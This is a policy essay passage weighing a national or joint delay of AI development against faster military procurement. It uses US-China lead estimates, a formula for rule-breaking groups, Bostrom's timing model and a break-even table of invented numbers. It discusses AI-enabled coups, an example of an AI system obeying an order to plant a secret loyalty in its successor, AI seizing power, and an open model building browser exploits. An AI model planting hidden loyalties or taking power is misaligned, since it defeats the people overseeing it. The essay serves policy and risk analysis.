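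A procurement delay would also give the people doing the work less reason to hurry. Biologists had to write safety rules before they could return to their own experiments, so they had a strong incentive to finish quickly. During a procurement delay, Pentagon officials would do most of the work while AI companies and their customers bore most of the losses, so officials who disliked reform could let the delay continue. Congress might get around this by setting an end date and making the Pentagon report on its progress, but a fixed date could end the delay too early. The balloon ban, for example, expired just as aircraft were becoming useful.

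None of the four halts was meant to give a procurement bureaucracy time to reform. Russia's proposal on field guns came closest, and its failure is discouraging for any international version of Davidson's idea. Countries with the best technology would have to wait for slower rivals to catch up, and would have as little reason to agree as such countries had in 1899.

A delay inside one country might be easier than the military halts, which were promises between governments with no authority above them to punish one that broke its word. Davidson is worried about companies and factions at home, and a state can pass laws against what they do, search their premises and arrest the people involved. That advantage disappears if a faction already controls the police, or if the government won't slow its own companies unless foreign ones slow down too.

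## What would a delay cost, and how would it change other risks?

A government that slows its own AI companies while foreign ones carry on uses up its lead. America's lead over China is probably between six and nine months, and reforming military procurement would take years. A delay would also make people wait longer for new medicines and give power to whoever enforced it. But a delay that helped the Pentagon catch up would also give alignment researchers, courts and legislatures more time.

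### How long could America slow down alone?

The most careful public estimate of the American lead over China in AI comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on subjects from hacking to mathematics. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model did about as well as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some unpublished, it did about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

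Other estimates of China's lag are both lower and higher. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March. But a small difference in scores can take months to make up, and DeepSeek's results suggest that public tests can make a lagging model look closer to the leader than it is. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips in other Asian countries, and American companies have improved their defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's output. Rankings also change fast. Kimi K3, from the Beijing firm Moonshot AI, was third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea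 Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Nobody has a good estimate of how long it would take to reform procurement. Half a century of American reviews produced only minor improvements, so completing the reform in three years would be quick.

By a rough calculation, a lead of a few months would do little to narrow Davidson's 90-year gap, which assumes a thirtyfold speed-up and a three-year lag. If Washington used an eight-month lead entirely for a delay, it could stop all progress for eight months or slow it by 22 percent for three years. Either way, it would give up 20 years' worth of ordinary progress, and the gap would shrink to 70 years. A 14-month lead would reduce the gap to 55 years. Washington would need a lead of nearly three years to reduce it to five.

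If the United States slowed AI development, China might slow down too, because it depends partly on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States so closely. Chinese developers distill American models and copy techniques that Americans have already proven. ChinaTalk therefore expects restrictions on American companies to erase a good part of the US lead, but probably not all of it.

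In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is also optimistic. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, America can use that compute to run more AI researchers and experiments, so it could speed up again when it needed to. He also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips or export controls failed.

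These arguments make a delay of a year or so look more acceptable, but one country's delay would still be too short for Davidson's purpose. Even if the usable lead doubled to 16 months, the military would still be 50 years behind at the end.

ChinaTalk also considers letting companies build new models at full speed but release them later. If American companies waited another six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, so the balance between the countries might hardly change. But the delay would worsen the domestic problem Davidson describes, unless the military got early access.

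American leaders might also never feel far enough ahead to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing AI so that risk prevention can keep up, but says democracies can slow only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a trip to Washington on which its author, Qian, asked people how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the anxiety about the lead is partly psychological. For example, people point to China's electricity supply, although China lacks the advanced chips needed to turn it into useful compute.

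### A joint delay

If both countries slowed equally, neither would gain on the other, and the delay could last as long as procurement reform required. But each would have to believe the other was slowing down, which inspectors could only partly confirm.

Neither government seems close to that degree of trust. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the idea an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant. Both reactions came before the two countries agreed to regular talks on AI, so their positions may have softened a little.

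A treaty can also create new reasons to fight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that during a pause, some countries might cheat in secret programmes, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in a conflict (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). A false accusation would be especially dangerous if the treaty let countries destroy a cheater's data centres, as Plan A does.

### A delay that leaks

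Davidson worries about rule-breakers, who are the least likely to obey a delay. A group that ignored the limits would gain on the companies that respected them and on the military that bought from those companies.

Suppose technology would otherwise advance at 30 times its old rate. The military needs two years to adopt it, while a rival can use it at once, so the gap without a delay is 60 years. The government limits progress to 2.5 times the old rate, which would bring the gap down to five years if everyone obeyed. One group secretly goes faster. Let *c* be the speed-up that the law allows, *x* the group's speed-up, *L* the military's lag, and *T* the number of years since the delay began. Once *T* is at least as long as *L*, the earlier gap formula gains a second term:

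gap = *c* × *L* + (*x* − *c*) × *T*

| Speed-up of the group that cheats | Gap after 2 years | Gap after 5 years | When the gap passes 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 years | 17.5 years | After 22 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 42.5 years | After about 7 years |
| 20 | 40 years | 92.5 years | After about 3 years |
| 30 | 60 years | 142.5 years | After 2 years |

The delay helps at first, even if a group cheats. But the gap grows for as long as that group goes faster than the law allows, and eventually it becomes larger than it would have been without the delay. Faster procurement can't solve this. Even if the Pentagon bought everything instantly, making *L* zero, the second term would remain, because the military could buy only what law-abiding companies had invented.

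The danger from a hidden group depends on how fast it could advance. It would have far fewer chips and staff than a large AI company, so it seems very unlikely to speed up all of technology by a factor of 20 or 30. But it could start from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that since January 2026 the best of these have been four months behind the most capable closed models on average. In hacking, they are six to seven months behind. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best AI within a year.

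A recent experiment by Epoch AI shows how such a model can exploit an adoption lag. When developers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, they publish the repair before users receive the update. GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, used the published repairs to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A limit on training new models would not prevent this kind of attack.

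The government could exempt its own military laboratories from the delay so that they could keep up with any group that cheated. Bostrom warns that this could move AI work out of civilian hands, with less public oversight, more emphasis on destructive uses and a higher risk of a coup. The exemption would protect the country from a private conspiracy, but it would give the most advanced technology to a few officials, who could form the kind of government clique that Davidson's post also describes as a danger.

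### Medicine and growth

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom uses the daily figure to argue that delaying superintelligence also does harm. He compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease deciding whether to have an operation, when either the operation or waiting could be fatal.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates, they would live about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching then increases average life expectancy if

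(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The model compares launching now with never launching, so the result is less startling than it looks. When Bostrom lets people wait while the technology gets safer, the best delay is often a few months or years. It is longer if the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting usually achieves little when safety hardly improves.

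On Bostrom's assumptions, about 7 percent of people alive today would die during a three-year delay. If the risk of launching immediately were 20 percent, the delay would benefit the average living person only if it cut the risk below about 14 percent. That is a lot to expect from procurement reform alone. This calculation roughly extends Bostrom's model, in which the disaster kills everyone. A coup would probably leave most people alive, so preventing one would count for less.

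In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who haven't been born yet. If their lives count too, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could justify a long wait. He stresses in the forum version that important factors like this are missing, and the paper doesn't recommend a particular policy. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, nevertheless reads it as mostly a case for rushing ahead, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is a little unfair, since Bostrom often favours a short pause once AI can match people but before anyone deploys it widely.

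Some delays would also slow medicine more than others. A ban on unlicensed weapons research would hardly affect it, and a limit on robot factories would mainly slow the production of goods. A halt to all AI research would slow medicine far more. Even then, 62 million lives a year is an upper limit on the loss, which would be that high only if superintelligence prevented every death as soon as it arrived.

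The same applies to economic growth. If robots could double output every year, three years of delay would leave people with an eighth of what they would otherwise have had on the same date. They would get the rest three years later, unless the delay never ended. Bostrom adds that a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources. He also points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so they would lose more from waiting.

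Amodei has personal reasons to want faster progress. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow it down.

### A faster restart

A delay can make technology advance faster afterwards. If a government limits AI models but lets companies keep building data centres, the spare chips will be ready on the day the limits end. Davidson made this criticism of Plan A.

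A restart like that could undo years of military procurement reform. A military that can tolerate being five years slower than its rival at the old rate of progress could tolerate only two months if weapons technology advanced 30 times as fast, and only 12 days if the extra chips made it advance 150 times as fast. Weapons technology would almost certainly speed up less than AI research, but a purchasing system that met the standard before the restart could still fail it a year later.

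A government can avoid most of this by limiting new chips as well as new models, and by raising the limits gradually. But it would then have to control chipmakers for longer, and better algorithms could still pile up unused. Bostrom adds that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker AI before stronger AI arrived. Soldiers would also have less experience with weaker AI to build doctrine on.

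### Power for the enforcers, comfort for the bureaucrats

A delay requires someone to decide who may train a model, build a factory or have an exemption. Bostrom fears that a control system strong enough to enforce a pause could push a country towards totalitarianism. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, strongly favour an international halt to the most advanced AI work. They rate its risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI as low, but its risk of permanently bad government as medium. These ratings are judgements, but the medium rating deserves some weight because it comes from people who want a halt. They also think a halt might have to last for decades, which would give the enforcers far more time to entrench themselves than a delay of a few years.

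An enforcement agency, like a monitoring agency, would be valuable to the people Davidson wants to stop if they controlled it. A president with loyal officials there could grant exemptions to friends and close down rivals. Congress could split the agency's powers among several bodies and make those powers expire unless it voted to renew them.

The delay might also remove the Pentagon's reason to reform, and Bostrom warns that governments might keep extending a temporary pause until it became permanent in practice. In another of his models, people test an AI system repeatedly and decide each time whether to launch it or keep working. They do better than people who learn nothing from tests, because they can launch early when the results are good and wait when the results are bad. This suggests that, instead of setting a fixed end date, a government would do better to relax its limits each time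 the military passed a test of its purchasing system. Bostrom notes that tests help only if leaders are willing to act on the results.

Missing a milestone should have consequences, since the Pentagon has already missed several deadlines that Congress set for overseeing military AI. It would make more sense for Congress to transfer the failed office's money and authority to another buyer than to end the delay, because ending it would leave the military facing new weapons before it was ready. The threat of a transfer would give officials something to lose, so companies and patients wouldn't be the only people bearing the burden of the wait.

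### More time for other slow institutions

Procurement is one of many processes that move more slowly than AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Legislatures have to write laws for machines that can do most jobs, and courts have to decide who is responsible when those machines cause harm. Axios reports that the AI Futures Project hopes a slowdown would give governments time to deal with mass job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies.

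Alignment research might benefit the most from a delay. If researchers don't yet know how to make very capable AI pursue the right goals, a few more years of work could prevent a disaster much worse than losing a war. They could also use the time to learn how to detect secret loyalties in AI, which the military must be able to do before it can safely buy AI from anyone.

How much researchers achieved during a delay would depend on when it came. Bostrom expects the fastest progress in the first weeks or months after they have a system that can match people, because they could then study that system and use it in their work. This supports Davidson's tentative preference for pausing late. However, a late delay would leave people exposed for longer to attackers who already had dangerous AI, without better AI to defend against them.

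A delay that ended when military procurement was ready could end years before the law or alignment research was ready. Tying the delay to procurement makes its goal clearer, but that goal leaves out some of the best reasons for waiting.

### Would haste lead to a coup, or caution to defeat?

Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought argue that competitive pressure could lead a military to adopt AI without adequate safeguards. They think countermeasures could make AI-enabled coups very unlikely, but only if they are in place before AI can help much with a coup. Rushing leaves less time for that work and gives people an excuse to skip it. In one of their examples, engineers at an AI company want a new system to refuse unethical orders, but managers overrule them, saying this would hurt productivity. The system later follows an order to plant a secret loyalty in the next generation, because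 nothing in its instructions forbids it.

A delay would therefore reduce both the risk that people use AI to seize power and the risk that AI seizes power itself. Forethought warns that these risks could combine if someone staged a successful coup with AI that only seemed loyal, and then lost power to the AI. If the coup happened in the country with the best AI, the coup's leader might be able to dominate the rest of the world and stay in power indefinitely.

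The strongest case against slowing down comes from people who fear another country more than their own leaders. In an essay about America and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because whichever countries lead will shape the rules for everyone else. In its view, America already has a large advantage in compute and mainly has to avoid wasting it. If a democracy slowed down to make its army safe and an autocracy didn't, the autocracy could end up with the better army.

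Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better AI model would produce military domination, when wars also depend on factories, energy, allies and logistics. This is a good objection at today's speeds, but a lead matters more when technology advances faster. If weapons technology advanced at twice the old rate, an eight-month lead would be worth 16 months of ordinary progress. At 30 times the old rate, it would be worth 20 years, roughly the advantage the coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

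A lead in AI doesn't guarantee a lead in weapons. Suppose America is eight months ahead of China in technology, but its military takes a year longer to adopt each new thing. American forces would then be four months behind Chinese ones, which at a thirtyfold speed-up is 10 years of progress at today's pace. If America used up its lead on a delay and its procurement didn't improve, the gap would grow to 30 years. The one-year difference is invented, since nobody has published reliable adoption times for China. Still, people worried about an autocracy have as much reason to want faster procurement as to oppose a delay.

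### Buying faster without a delay

Unlike a slowdown in technology, faster military procurement doesn't delay medical advances or require a treaty with China. It also narrows the gap with both foreign rivals and private groups. If the Pentagon could adopt new technology within a few months, a company with a secret drone factory would have little advantage, and Davidson's argument for a delay would mostly no longer apply.

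A delay could also make it easier for the country's own leaders to carry out a coup, if obedient robots replaced soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Private groups would be weaker relative to the state, but its leaders would face fewer checks.

Which danger is larger depends on what the military buys and who controls it. Better network defences, supplied by several companies and overseen by Congress, would protect against outsiders without giving a president much new power over citizens. A large robot army under one command would also protect against outsiders, but it could give a president more power than any private arsenal could give a company executive. Faster procurement is the better choice when the safeguards are ready. If they aren't, a short delay might be worthwhile because it would give people time to build them.

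### A break-even example

A delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risks of overmatch, coups and misaligned AI by more than the combined harm from lost benefits and added risk from rival countries. The example below uses invented numbers to compare three policies over three years. One point is a one-percentage-point change in the chance of a disaster as bad as human extinction, with lesser disasters and lost benefits counting proportionally less. A negative score means the policy is better than doing nothing.

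| What changes | Joint delay | The same delay by one country | Faster procurement, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private group overmatches the military | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| The state's own leaders stage a coup | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Misaligned AI causes a catastrophe | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| A rival country dominates | +1 | +8 | −1 |
| Medicine and growth lost | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−5** | **+2** | **−2** |

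On these numbers, a joint delay is the best policy, but the same delay by one country is worse than doing nothing. The two differ only in the risk from a rival, and a delay is exactly as good as doing nothing if that risk rises by 6 points. A treaty that a strong enough country broke could do as much damage as having no treaty.

No reasonable change to any of the other numbers makes the joint delay worse than doing nothing. If the delay cut the risk from misaligned AI by only 1 point, the total would still be −2. If the delay stopped nearly all the benefits of AI for three years, the loss would be about 6 points on Bostrom's assumptions instead of 2, and the total would be −1.

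But the joint delay compares less favorably with faster procurement than with doing nothing. The two policies come out equal if the delay gains only 1 point from reducing the risk of misaligned AI, and the delay comes out worse if it loses 6 points of benefits. So a government choosing between them would mostly have to judge how much alignment research could achieve in three years, which has little to do with military procurement.

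The case for buying faster depends most on the figure for coups. If rushed purchases raised the risk of a coup by 5 percentage points instead of 2, faster procurement would be worse than doing nothing. The Pentagon can influence this risk more than most of the others, because the risk depends on whether officials check the machines for hidden loyalties and settle whose orders the machines obey before buying them in large numbers.
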